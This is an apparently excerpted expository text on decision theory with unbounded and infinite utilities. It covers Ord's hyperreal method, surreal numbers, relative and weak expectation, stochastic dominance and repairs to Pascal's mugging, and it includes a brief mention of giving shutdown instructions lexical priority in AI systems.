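The hyperreal numbers include infinite numbers that follow the rules of ordinary arithmetic, so they keep differences that are lost when every infinite value is written as ∞. We can write each hyperreal as an endless list of ordinary numbers. The list (5, 5, 5, …) stands for 5. The list (1, 2, 3, …) stands for an infinite number called ω (omega), which is larger than 5 because its list is larger from the sixth position onwards.

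Arithmetic works position by position, so ω + 1 is (2, 3, 4, …), which is larger than ω, and ω/2 is (½, 1, 1½, …), which is smaller. The list (1, ½, ⅓, …) stands for 1/ω, which is infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number.

Some lists, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …), never settle on one number. To decide which number such a list stands for, mathematicians use an ultrafilter, a rule that decides for every set of positions whether that set or the remaining positions count. The example stands for 1 if the odd positions count and 0 if the even positions do. Many ultrafilters exist, but nobody can specify one completely.

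### Ord's value for the St Petersburg game

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses hyperreals to give infinite sums more precise values. Bounded utility changes how people should choose even in finite cases, and he thinks it is premature to adopt it when the problem may lie in the mathematics.

Ord's method replaces an infinite sum with the list of its running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … becomes (1, 2, 3, …), which is ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … becomes 2ω. To value a gamble, Ord goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies each by its probability. The St Petersburg game pays only 2, 4, 8 and so on, so most levels add nothing.

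| Utility level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level × probability | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The running total at level n is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down. The game is therefore worth L, the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. A 50% chance of playing the game halves every entry in the last row, so it is worth exactly L/2.

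L is infinite but much smaller than ω. If heaven is worth ω, even a one-in-a-million chance of heaven is better than a St Petersburg ticket, because from about the 25-millionth position onward, every entry in the list for ω/1,000,000 is larger than the matching entry in the list for L. Ord calls values like L "lesser infinities".

The result depends on the order in which we add the terms. If we add the game's terms toss by toss instead of level by level, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or ω. After a million steps, the running total is a million toss by toss and 19 level by level. If the game is worth ω, a ticket is as good as heaven and better than a 99% chance of heaven, so the order can change what a person should choose. Ord can reply that utility levels have a natural order, from small to large, while the outcomes of a gamble do not.

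But adding by utility level can value a game below one that pays less however the coin lands. Suppose the organiser raises every prize by one unit, to 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. At level 8, the running total for the improved game is only 2.75, against 3 for the original, because the 9-unit prize has not been counted yet. At level 9 it rises to 3.875, but the improved game falls behind again at 16, 32 and every later power of two. If the ultrafilter contains the set of these levels, the improved game is worth slightly less than the original.

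Ord treats a claim as true only if it holds for every ultrafilter, and as indeterminate if it holds for some and not others. By that standard, it is indeterminate whether the extra unit improves the game. He also acknowledges that his method cannot guarantee that doubling the utility in every state doubles a gamble's value. He suggests ordering the possible results from worst to best and summing their utilities, weighted by probability, until a probability of 1/ω remains. An extra unit on every prize then adds one unit of value, less an infinitesimal, and doubling every prize doubles the value. But a 50% chance of a ticket is then worth half a unit less than half the ticket's value.

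The St Petersburg game gives an even chance of winning 2 units or playing a version of the game with every prize doubled. Suppose a method values a mixture at the average of its parts and doubles a game's value when its prizes double. The game's value V must then satisfy V = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2V = 1 + V. Ordinary ∞ satisfies this equation, but only because adding 1 to ∞ makes no difference. No hyperreal satisfies it, so a method that gives the game a hyperreal value must break at least one of the two rules.

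Ord's original method also gives values to games with losses. It starts with the smallest gains and losses and works outwards. In the Pasadena game, this follows the order of the tosses, so the game is worth ln 2, give or take an infinitesimal. If every second prize of a St Petersburg game becomes a loss, the game is worth either 0 or 1, depending on the ultrafilter. It is therefore no worse than nothing whichever ultrafilter is used, but whether it is better or worse than a sure half unit depends on the ultrafilter.

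### Where Ord and Christiano disagree

Christiano's first proofs appear in his post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, where he says that extending the real numbers does not avoid any of his contradictions. Ord assigns infinite values without contradiction and does not discuss Christiano's proofs. Both can be right, because they disagree about a principle of choice rather than about which numbers to use.

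Christiano's first proof replaces each prize of happy years with an even chance of the next prize or nothing. This improves every branch but leaves the overall chances unchanged. The table shows how each replacement affects Ord's running total at the level of 27 years.

| Prize exchanged | Chance | Change in the running total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | +8/32 |
| 1 year | 1/4 | +4/32 |
| 3 years | 1/8 | +6/32 |
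| 9 years | 1/16 | +9/32 |
| 27 years | 1/32 | −27/32 |

The last exchange counts as a loss because it replaces 27 years with a chance of 81 years, and the running total has not yet reached 81. This loss exactly cancels the gains from the earlier exchanges. When the total reaches 81 years, that exchange becomes a gain, but exchanging the 81-year prize produces a new loss that again cancels all the gains. The exchanges never change the running total, so the gamble has the same value before and after them.

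Ord must therefore reject dominance for infinitely many branches. He must also reject the weaker version in Christiano's follow-up, because the values he assigns to gambles satisfy the in-between rule, with a three-quarter chance of a gamble worth three quarters as much as the gamble. Christiano's proof doesn't use numerical values, so anyone who accepts dominance for infinitely many branches faces his contradiction whatever values they assign. In a later addition to the post, Christiano wrote that he had become more sympathetic to giving up dominance, though he would still find it jarring.

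Ord discusses the issue as a conflict with a version of the sure-thing principle, which says that a gamble cannot be worth more than every one of its possible results. Suppose someone will live forever but be happy only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Her running total of happy days matches the one in the St Petersburg table, so her life is also worth L. On Ord's account, she should be willing to exchange it for a St Petersburg ticket with prizes in happy days, even though she knows that the ticket will leave her with finitely many happy days and that she will regret the exchange.

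He considers denying that any guaranteed outcome can have a value like L. Tickets would then rank above every finite outcome and below every infinite one. But such values arise naturally for infinite futures, where happiness may become ever more thinly spread, so he would rather give up the principle. He expects this to have a drawback, as in the case of Lin, who would still pay $100 to swap each known prize for a fresh ticket because L is larger than any finite sum.

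Ord's account also violates continuity, because every ordinary chance of ω is better than L, so none is exactly as good. He would either drop the axiom or allow infinitesimal chances. His theory is also fanatical, because any ordinary chance of an infinite good, however small, outweighs every finite good. He suspects that the answer is to limit how much morality can demand of people, rather than to change the values.

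### Surreal numbers

Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, which John Conway invented. They are built in stages. Each new number lies between a set of earlier numbers on its left and another set on its right, either of which may be empty. The first number is 0, for which both sets are empty. Putting 0 on the left and nothing on the right gives 1, and putting 0 on the left and 1 on the right gives ½. Putting all the whole numbers on the left and nothing on the right gives ω, and the next stage gives ω − 1, which lies between all the whole numbers and ω. The surreals include every ordinary number, and constructing them doesn't require an ultrafilter.

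Ordinary arithmetic again applies, and ω − ω is 0. A gamble with a 90% chance of heaven and a 10% chance of an infinitely bad hell is worth 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω. Swapping the probabilities makes it worth −0.8ω. Wagering for God is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to, since ω is greater than ω/2.

Chen and Rubio prove a version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem for surreal utilities. They keep completeness and transitivity, and extend independence and continuity to surreal probabilities. If heaven has utility ω, then a 1/ω chance of heaven and otherwise nothing is as good as a sure 1 unit, because 1/ω × ω = 1.

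A lottery with one ticket for every whole number, each equally likely to win $10, illustrates what an infinitesimal probability might mean. A person may gladly accept a free ticket but refuse to pay any amount for it, however small. Her probability of winning would then be above zero but below every positive real number. Standard probability theory does not allow such a fair lottery, so a person who uses these probabilities needs a different theory of how to add them.

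Surreal numbers also change the conclusion of Pascal's Wager. Chen and Rubio consider someone who takes three gods seriously. Zeus rewards only his followers, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists. A life without any afterlife is worth 100 units.

| | Zeus exists (50%) | Athena exists (30%) | Apollo exists (10%) | No god exists (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
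| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 | 0.7ω + 10 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 | −0.1ω + 10 |

Following Zeus is better here. If the probabilities are instead 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, following Zeus is worth 0.1ω + 50 and atheism is worth 0.3ω + 50, so atheism is better. The argument now works for only some of the people who give God some chance of existing, because the better choice depends on how likely they think each god is.

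A very large finite value for salvation would give similar results, but it could not represent everyone's preferences. In another of their examples, Theresa gives Odin a 60% chance of existing and Ra a 40% chance, and each offers an afterlife worth ω. Following Odin has an expected value 0.2ω higher, so no sum of money would persuade her to follow Ra instead. If salvation had a finite value and she valued money in proportion to the amount, a large enough bribe would persuade her.

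However, surreal numbers include infinities far larger than ω. If Apollo offers a reward infinitely greater than anything Zeus can offer or threaten, atheism is better even if Apollo has a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing. Only an infinitesimal probability could prevent this. Under this theory, the choice therefore depends on the largest promised reward, much as a fanatic's choice does with finite prizes.

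Chen and Rubio limit their theory to finitely many states. It can rank wagers, mixed strategies and choices between gods, but it does not yet assign a value to the St Petersburg or Pasadena games.

### Ranked utilities

Someone who needs only a few levels of importance can use ranked, or lexical, utilities, like the pairs of numbers that described Maggie's choices. The second number only breaks ties, so a pair (a, b) behaves like aω + b. Pairs satisfy every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom except continuity, but Ord points out that they cannot represent the many values between levels, such as L. They also do not help with infinite games within one level. For example, if the second number counts happy years and has no limit, a St Petersburg game in happy years still has no finite average.

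In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) apply the idea to an AI system that should shut down when a person tells it to. With ordinary utilities, a valuable enough task could outweigh the instruction. They give the instruction lexical priority, so success at the task matters only when choosing between acts that respect the instruction equally well. The drawback of any strict priority is that exact ties may be rare. If two acts' chances of respecting the instruction differ by even one in a trillion, the task has no influence on the choice.

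### Relative expectation

We can sometimes compare two gambles without giving either a value. In 2008, the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed a way to do this called relative expectation theory. For each state, a person subtracts the second gamble's utility from the first's and multiplies the difference by the state's probability. She then adds up the products and prefers the first gamble if the sum is positive. When both gambles have finite expected utilities, the sum equals the difference between them, so the rule agrees with ordinary expected utility theory.

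Suppose an altered St Petersburg game pays one unit less if the first heads comes on the first toss and three units more if it comes on the second.

| First heads on toss | Chance | St Petersburg game | Altered game | Difference × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 7 | +3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 or later | 1/8 | 16 or more | The same | 0 |

The differences add up to +¼ unit, so the altered game is better, even though both games have infinite expected utility. The rule also ranks the concert above the dull meeting when each carries the same tiny chance of the same St Petersburg game. The game's payoffs cancel in the states where it occurs, so the concert is better by almost 8 units.

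Relative expectation can compare two gambles only if the positive differences or the negative differences have a finite total. If both totals are infinite, the sum depends on the order of its terms, as in the Pasadena game. Relative expectation therefore cannot compare the Pasadena game with a sure half unit. It also cannot compare two St Petersburg tickets that depend on separate coins, even though the tickets offer the same prizes with the same chances. One coin may give a long run of tails while the other does not, so the differences in each direction have an infinite total.

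Averaging the differences within groups of states first, in order to get more verdicts, can lead to a contradiction. If we do this with Christiano's gamble and take each exchange as a group, every group has a positive average. The exchanged gamble then comes out better than the original, although the two have identical prizes and chances. Relative expectation avoids the contradiction by leaving such pairs unranked, which means giving up completeness. Lin would still trade away every prize under relative expectation, because the St Petersburg game beats any sure sum by an infinite amount.

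### Weak expectation

In 2008, Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing a game by its average result over many plays. A game has a weak expectation of v if, for any margin of error, the probability that the average result falls within that margin of v approaches 1 as the number of plays increases. He showed that the weak expectation of the Pasadena game is ln 2, or about 0.69.

This gives a reason to choose 0.69 over the other totals we can get by rearranging the game's terms, because the average of a million actual results does not depend on the order in which we list the possible outcomes. The Altadena game, which pays one unit more for every outcome, has a weak expectation of about 1.69. It is therefore better than the Pasadena game even if the two use separate coins, a case that relative expectation does not settle.

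The average payoff in the Pasadena game settles slowly. In a million plays, there is about a 6% chance that a single gain or loss will exceed a million units and so move the average by more than 1 unit. In a trillion plays, there is still about a 3% chance that a single gain or loss will exceed a trillion units.

As the number of plays grows, the chance that the average payoff is far from the game's weak expectation approaches zero. If someone plays forever, however, the average will almost certainly keep moving far from that value, which is why Easwaran called this kind of expectation weak. A player who fixes a large number of plays in advance and pays half a unit for each will very probably come out ahead. But if the casino can choose when to stop, it can wait for an enormous loss that leaves her behind.

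The St Petersburg game has no weak expectation, because its average keeps rising as the number of plays grows. The version in which every second prize becomes a loss has none either, because single results are too large for the average to settle. More fundamentally, the long run may not matter to someone who will play only once. Weak expectation gives her a consistent way to value the Pasadena game, but Fine's proof shows that the usual axioms do not require her to adopt it.

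### Stochastic dominance alone

Tarsney proposes stochastic dominance as the whole theory of rational choice, so one option is rationally better than another only if it stochastically dominates the other. The table compares this rule with the previous two, with weak expectation applied to each game separately.

| Choice | Relative expectation | Weak expectation | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
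| Pasadena or Altadena, same coin | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
| Pasadena or Altadena, separate coins | Unranked | Altadena | Altadena |
| St Petersburg or the altered game, same coin | Altered game | Unranked | Unranked |
| Two St Petersburg tickets, separate coins | Unranked | Unranked | Equally good |
| Pasadena or a sure half unit | Unranked | Pasadena | Unranked |

Stochastic dominance also ranks a St Petersburg ticket above a 50% chance of getting one. But it doesn't settle many ordinary choices, such as whether to save one life for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three, so it seems too weak to be a complete theory.

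Tarsney answers that people are also uncertain about everything their choice does not affect. If a person cares about the total value of the world, she must add the result of her choice to a background that includes past lives, distant lives and much else she knows little about. Adding the same uncertain background to both options can make one of them stochastically dominant.

To see how, suppose the background alone falls short of some target for total value. Saving one life for certain closes the gap if the shortfall is no more than one life. The gamble closes it if the gamble succeeds and the shortfall is no more than three lives. If the background is spread widely enough, a shortfall of up to three lives is about three times as likely as a shortfall of up to one. The gamble succeeds half the time, so it still gives a better chance of reaching the target. If this holds for every target,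 the gamble stochastically dominates the sure rescue.

Suppose the probabilities of background values fall exponentially on both sides of a central value, by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every b lives further away. A larger b means more uncertainty about the background value. The table gives the smallest b at which each gamble dominates saving one life for certain.

| Gamble | Average lives saved | Smallest b, in lives |
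|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of saving 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 50% chance of saving 2.1 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 1-in-a-million chance of saving 2 million | 2 | 1.3 million |
| 1-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹⁴ | 1 million |
| 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁸⁰ | 10²⁰ |

For ordinary gambles, modest uncertainty is enough to require the option with the higher average, but for extreme long shots, the chance of success matters far more than the size of the prize. In about one in b of the cases where the background alone misses a low target, it misses by less than a life, so the sure rescue makes up the shortfall. A gamble with a probability p of success can help in at most a fraction p of all the cases where the background misses the target, however large the prize, so it cannot dominate the sure rescue unless p is at least about 1/b.

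If b is a billion lives, stochastic dominance requires her to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million people to saving one person for certain. If the chance is only 10⁻²⁰, she may accept or refuse the gamble, however large the prize. The minimum probability at which a gamble can dominate rises with the number of people she could save for certain. For a thousand people, it is about one in a million.

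The same background lets the rule settle more choices about infinite games. With b at a billion units, a St Petersburg ticket dominates any sure sum up to about 30 units and is unranked against larger sums. The Pasadena game remains unranked against every sure sum, because it raises the chances of both extremely good and extremely bad totals.

The argument depends on the shape of the background uncertainty as well as its width. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, they fall faster than exponentially in the tails. For very low targets, a single life would then make up almost every shortfall that three lives would, so the 50% chance of saving three never dominates the sure rescue, however wide the curve. The argument also depends on what a person cares about. Tarsney claims only that this kind of uncertainty looks unavoidable for those who judge options partly by the total value of the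 resulting world. Someone who cares only about her own remaining years may have far too little of it.

Another difficulty is that learning about distant lives can change what she ought to do. If historians established exactly how well the ancient Egyptians lived, her background uncertainty would shrink, and a gamble that had been required might become optional. Bounded utility also makes choices depend on lives they cannot affect. On this view, however, learning about those lives can only change whether the gamble is required or optional, as long as the gamble still has the higher average.

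Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave a choice undefined whenever neither option dominates. He would rather use dominance only when expected values fail. That gives more guidance, but someone with unbounded utility would have to accept every long shot with a high enough finite expected value. Tarsney's proposal is attractive because it leaves her free to refuse such gambles.

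She can also use another theory to choose between gambles when neither stochastically dominates the other. Any utility function that always rises with total value, even a bounded one, is consistent with stochastic dominance. A person with such a function must therefore take any gamble that dominates the alternative once she includes background value, so her choice of function matters only when neither gamble dominates.

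## Working through Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a gamble with two finite outcomes. Most of the earlier paradoxes needed an infinite prize or an endless list of prizes, so this case is a harder test for any fix that deals only with infinity.

### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, named the problem in a blog post. *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated powers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

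The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the chance that he is telling the truth seems much greater than one in 3↑↑↑↑3. A person would still refuse to pay. Yudkowsky worried that a computer program that multiplied every probability by the stakes would have nothing to stop it from paying.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, uses smaller numbers and a reward in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal in an alley. Pascal's utility is proportional to happy days of life, with no upper limit, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return for the wallet. The expected reward is

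10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days.

Pascal values his wallet at one day of life, so handing it over gains him 99 days on average, and he does. If the mugger had promised 10 quadrillion days, Pascal would only have broken even.

Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity. The mugger replies, correctly, that his offer contains no infinite values. The expected gains are 100 and the expected losses are 1, so the calculation has a finite answer. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem also applies to the choice, because the gamble has only two outcomes.

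### Why doubt does not keep up with the promise

Earlier in Bostrom's story, the mugger offers money and Pascal resists. He sees perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times what is in his wallet, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times what is in it. When the mugger offers happy days, Pascal loses his wallet because he gives the same probability to every promise the mugger might make. If he lowered the probability as the promise grew, he might give 10⁻¹⁶ to a promise of 10¹⁶ days and 10⁻¹⁸ to 10¹⁸ days, and no promise would be worth more than one day in expectation.

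A sensible person should arguably become more doubtful as the promise grows, but the usual way of making this precise does not produce enough doubt. Occam's razor favours simple hypotheses, and Ray Solomonoff turned it into a rule for assigning probabilities before any evidence comes in. Roughly, each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million.

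Under this rule, a promise becomes less likely as its description gets longer, but an enormous number can have a short description. Written out in full, a googolplex (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰) would fill more paper than the universe could hold, yet a short program can calculate it. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, including the physics of his home world and his reasons for making the offer, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹. The table ignores the few extra bits needed to name each number.

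| Lives promised | Bits needed to write the number in full | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 60 | 10⁻²⁸³ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 333 | 10⁻²⁰¹ |
| A googolplex | About 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ | A googolplex divided by 10³⁰¹ |

Dividing a googolplex by 10³⁰¹ only subtracts 301 from an exponent of 10¹⁰⁰, so it makes almost no difference.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, objects that Bostrom's number is too small to show the problem. He would give a random person less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers, and would therefore refuse an offer of 10¹⁸ happy days. This is a fair criticism of the number, but the mugger can easily choose a bigger one, because he speaks after Pascal has named a probability and can raise the promise by adding a few symbols.

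We could penalise hypotheses that need a great deal of computation, as well as those with long descriptions. Yudkowsky asks whether such a penalty would be true or merely convenient. It would count against the existence of distant galaxies, because a painted backdrop of tiny lights takes far less computation than real stars.

### De Blanc's theorem

A person who uses such probabilities has a problem even if no mugger ever appears. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent about to try something new. Its hypotheses include every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far, and each rule predicts an outcome. De Blanc makes two main assumptions:

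- Every such rule has a probability above zero, and a computer program can calculate a lower limit for it, such as 1/2ⁿ for rule number n.
- A computer program can calculate the utility of each outcome, and utility is unbounded.

He proves that the agent's expected utility then never settles on a finite number.

The proof starts with a list of all computer programs, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. No program can calculate a function that is always greater than B. Suppose one could, and call the function F. Then we could write a program that works out its own number on the list, p, and prints F(p). Because program p is one of the first p programs, B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F(p) is greater than B(p).

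Each program that prints a number gives us a hypothesis about the world. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen, then predicts an outcome with a utility at least as large as that number. Such an outcome exists because utility is unbounded, and a computer can find it by searching.

The probabilities of these hypotheses can fall only so fast, because each has a lower limit that a program can calculate. B outgrows everything a program can calculate, so it overtakes the falling probabilities again and again. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility greater than 1 divided by their probability. Each adds at least one unit to the sum, as each toss does in the St Petersburg game. (If the outcomes are bad, it subtracts at least one unit instead.)

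*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If the agent's utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, no policy has a defined expected utility. If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. This applies both to paying the mugger and to walking past him.

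The 2009 version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc admits that this is like caring about perceptions of one's family instead of the family itself. The theorem does not cover other utility functions, though a similar argument might apply to them. An agent could also avoid the result by ruling out some computable hypotheses or by having utilities that no program can calculate, but de Blanc suggests that bounded utility may be the simplest answer.

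The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to keep unbounded utility by assigning probabilities that fall fast enough as the stakes grow. Preferring simple hypotheses is a reasonable way to set probabilities, but it does not make them fall that fast. Something else has to connect the size of the stakes to their probability.

### Hanson's penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested tying the probability to the number of people affected. If one person's choice about whether to hand over five dollars decides the fate of N people, very few people can be making such a choice, while N people have their fate decided by it. Someone who could be any of these people should therefore assign only about a 1/N chance to being the one who decides. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty". He allows that up to ten people might share responsibility for someone's fate, and that up to ten such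 decisions might settle it, which gives a chance of at most 100/N.

The size of the promise now cancels out. Suppose the mugger's story has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ before we consider who makes the decision. The expected number of lives saved is N × 10⁻¹⁶ × 1/N = 10⁻¹⁶, whether N is a thousand or a googolplex.

Yudkowsky objects that a person who reasons like this can't respond properly to strong evidence. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives and then tears open the sky to show his control room. Someone who began with a probability of one in a googolplex would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to take the promise seriously. Her eyes deliver about a million bits a second, or 3 × 10¹⁵ in a century. She can come to believe that the mugger has strange powers, but not that he will save that many people.

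She would have the same trouble with science. Suppose a colleague finds simple equations that fit everything known about dark energy, and the equations imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying civilisation, so they would have enormous influence. If she applies the penalty, she has to reject the equations however well they fit the observations.

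Yudkowsky later noticed that the penalty makes her actions more sensible than her beliefs. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the probability that he is honest from 1/N to a billion/N. With N lives at stake, paying saves a billion lives in expectation, so she should pay. Her decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. But she pays while almost certain that it will do no good, which Yudkowsky finds unsatisfactory. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability was a mistake and start again.

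The penalty is not enough without a second one for complexity. If the probability of saving N lives is exactly 1/N, paying five dollars saves one life on average. The mugger can keep making offers with different values of N, and each would add another expected life, so the total would have no limit. Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties and thinks the sum should then converge. He knew of no better answer in 2013, but he described the problem as wide open.

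Hanson's reasoning works best when the people at stake could have been making the decision themselves. It does not obviously apply to Bostrom's Pascal, who would receive all the happy days himself. We could extend it by saying that only one day in a life of 10¹⁸ days can be the day of the decision. Yudkowsky similarly suggests extending it from people to any points in a chain of causes. But the extension is harder to defend for other goods, such as beautiful stones, because someone who valued them would not be surprised to find that she, rather than a stone, was making the choice.

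### Rewards that do not come from the mugger

Another common reply is that the mugger might do the opposite of what he promises. Critics of the original wager can say that a god who rewards belief and a god who punishes it cancel out. Yudkowsky points out that finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match almost exactly. Suppose Pascal thinks that paying might instead cost him 10¹⁸ happy days. Paying is still better unless the chance of that loss is at least 99% of the chance of the reward. If the promise were a googolplex of days, the two chances would have to agree to about 10¹⁰⁰ decimal places. The mugger's words are at least slight evidence for one result over the other, so there is no reason to expect such a match.

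Pascal could also ask whether some other use of the money is more likely to bring the same reward. He might spend the 10 livres on medicine for a sick child, who might grow up to discover how to make people live for quadrillions of years. This would require a long series of unlikely events, but so would a reward from the mugger. The mugger is not obviously the better bet, and he has given Pascal no good reason to think he is.

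This is a good reason to keep the wallet, but it creates a worse problem, because Pascal now has no stable way to choose between medicine and anything else. If remote possibilities can justify buying medicine, they matter for every other choice. The better option may keep changing as he thinks of stranger possibilities. If he ignores possibilities below some probability, those just above it will largely determine his decision.

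A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that anyone who pays will attract more muggers once word gets around. This loss is real but finite, so the mugger can offset it with a larger promise. Even if Pascal would lose 10,000 happy days by paying, a promise of more than 10²⁰ happy days could make up for it.

### Bostrom's numbers under each repair

The table applies the repairs to Bostrom's offer, taking Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ as given. The bounded utility function is n/(n + K), where n is the number of happy days at stake and K is one million.

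| Approach | Result with Bostrom's numbers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without a limit | Average gain of 99 days | Pay |
| Bounded utility | Wallet worth 10⁻⁶, offer worth at most 10⁻¹⁶ | Refuse |
| Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Chance too small to count | Refuse |
| Tail discounting, one millionth at each end | Prize falls in the part cut off | Refuse |
| Sotala's test of one success in a lifetime | Would need 10¹⁶ similar offers | Refuse |
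| Hanson's penalty, extended to days | Expected reward of 10⁻¹⁶ days | Refuse |
| Ranking only finite gambles, or those with finite averages | Average gain of 99 days | Pay |
| Hyperreal or surreal utilities | Average gain of 99 days | Pay |
| Relative or weak expectation | Average gain of 99 days | Pay |
| Stochastic dominance alone | Neither option dominates | Either |
| Modelling view | Depends on Pascal's preferences | Pay if they fit the linear scale |

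Pascal's mugging involves only finite numbers, so the richer number systems do not help, because they follow ordinary arithmetic in finite cases. Rules that exclude infinite gambles do not apply either. These repairs give sensible answers about heaven or the St Petersburg game, but someone who adopts one needs another reason to refuse the mugger.

Some of the refusals depend on the exact numbers. If K is above about 10¹⁶ days, Pascal should pay even though his utility has an upper limit. Monton's threshold only just excludes the offer. Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger has the powers. If he were sure that anyone with such powers would keep his word, the chance of the reward would also be one in a quadrillion, which is above the threshold, and the offer would be worth 1,000 days.

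Stochastic dominance allows Pascal to refuse because he counts only his own days. Someone who cared about everyone's happy days would also have to consider her uncertainty about the total. If that uncertainty had the exponential shape used earlier, with b above about 10¹⁶ days, paying would dominate refusing. That is about 330 billion lives of 82 years each, which is not an outlandish amount of uncertainty about all past, present and future lives. Tarsney's rule may therefore require an altruist who accepts Pascal's probability to take Bostrom's offer.

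### Whether Pascal's preferences fit the scale

On the modelling view, we cannot assume that Pascal's utility is proportional to happy days just because he says that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. The promised 10¹⁸ days are about 200,000 times the current age of the universe, and we have to ask whether his preferences between gambles follow the same pattern over so many days.

Suppose a lottery that Pascal trusts completely offers him a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days in exchange for one happy day. If he would refuse on reflection, his preferences are not linear in happy days, and the expected net gain of 99 days gives him no reason to accept. In that case, refusing to give the mugger his wallet is not an arithmetic mistake.

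His refusal must still be consistent with his other choices. Suppose he would always exchange a sure number of happy days for a 10% chance of eleven times as many. If he starts with one day, sixteen such exchanges give him a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ days. By independence and transitivity, he must prefer this chance to the single day. The mugger offers the same chance of a prize more than twenty times as large, so to refuse the mugger, he must also refuse at least one of the exchanges.

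That may be reasonable. After ten exchanges the prize is about 71 million happy years, and he might well prefer those years for certain to a 10% chance of 781 million. But if K is one million days, he would refuse the exchange once he was assured of about 28 years, which many people would consider too cautious.

If he would accept every exchange, and the lottery as well, the linear scale does describe his preferences. The modelling view then gives him no way to avoid paying. His utilities are finite, his preferences satisfy all the axioms, and the option the calculation favours is the one he prefers at those odds. He could still decide that 10⁻¹⁶ was too high a probability for the mugger's story, but he would need a reason other than the size of the loss he wants to avoid.

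### Arguments for taking the long shot

Wilkinson, Kowalczyk and Tarsney each defend part of the view that a person may, or should, gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Their arguments concern gambles with known probabilities, so they do not show that anyone should believe a mugger.

#### Wilkinson's argument from uncertainty

Wilkinson compares two ways of giving $2,000 to charity. One buys malaria nets and saves a life for certain. The other pays for research that has a tiny chance of allowing enormous numbers of happy people to live in the far future. He argues that the research is better if the number of people is large enough, however small the chance.

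One of Wilkinson's arguments uses events that the donor cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient India. If she is uncertain enough about the value of those lives, adding them to both options can make the research stochastically dominate the nets, so she should prefer the research. But suppose she rejects fanaticism and would choose the nets if she knew exactly how well those people had lived, whatever the answer was. She would then prefer the research now, while knowing that any historical discovery that settled the question would change her mind. He thinks this is deeply irrational. A fanatic avoids it by preferring the research both before and after the discovery.

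The main objection is that fanatics have very similar problems. Lin, with her St Petersburg tickets, could also predict that learning a result would change her mind, whatever it was. Wilkinson's argument also relies on the idea that unaffected lives should make no difference, and Russell proved that this conflicts with stochastic dominance once we add compensation. So the argument shows that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks, but not that accepting it has smaller ones.

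#### Kowalczyk's rescue cases

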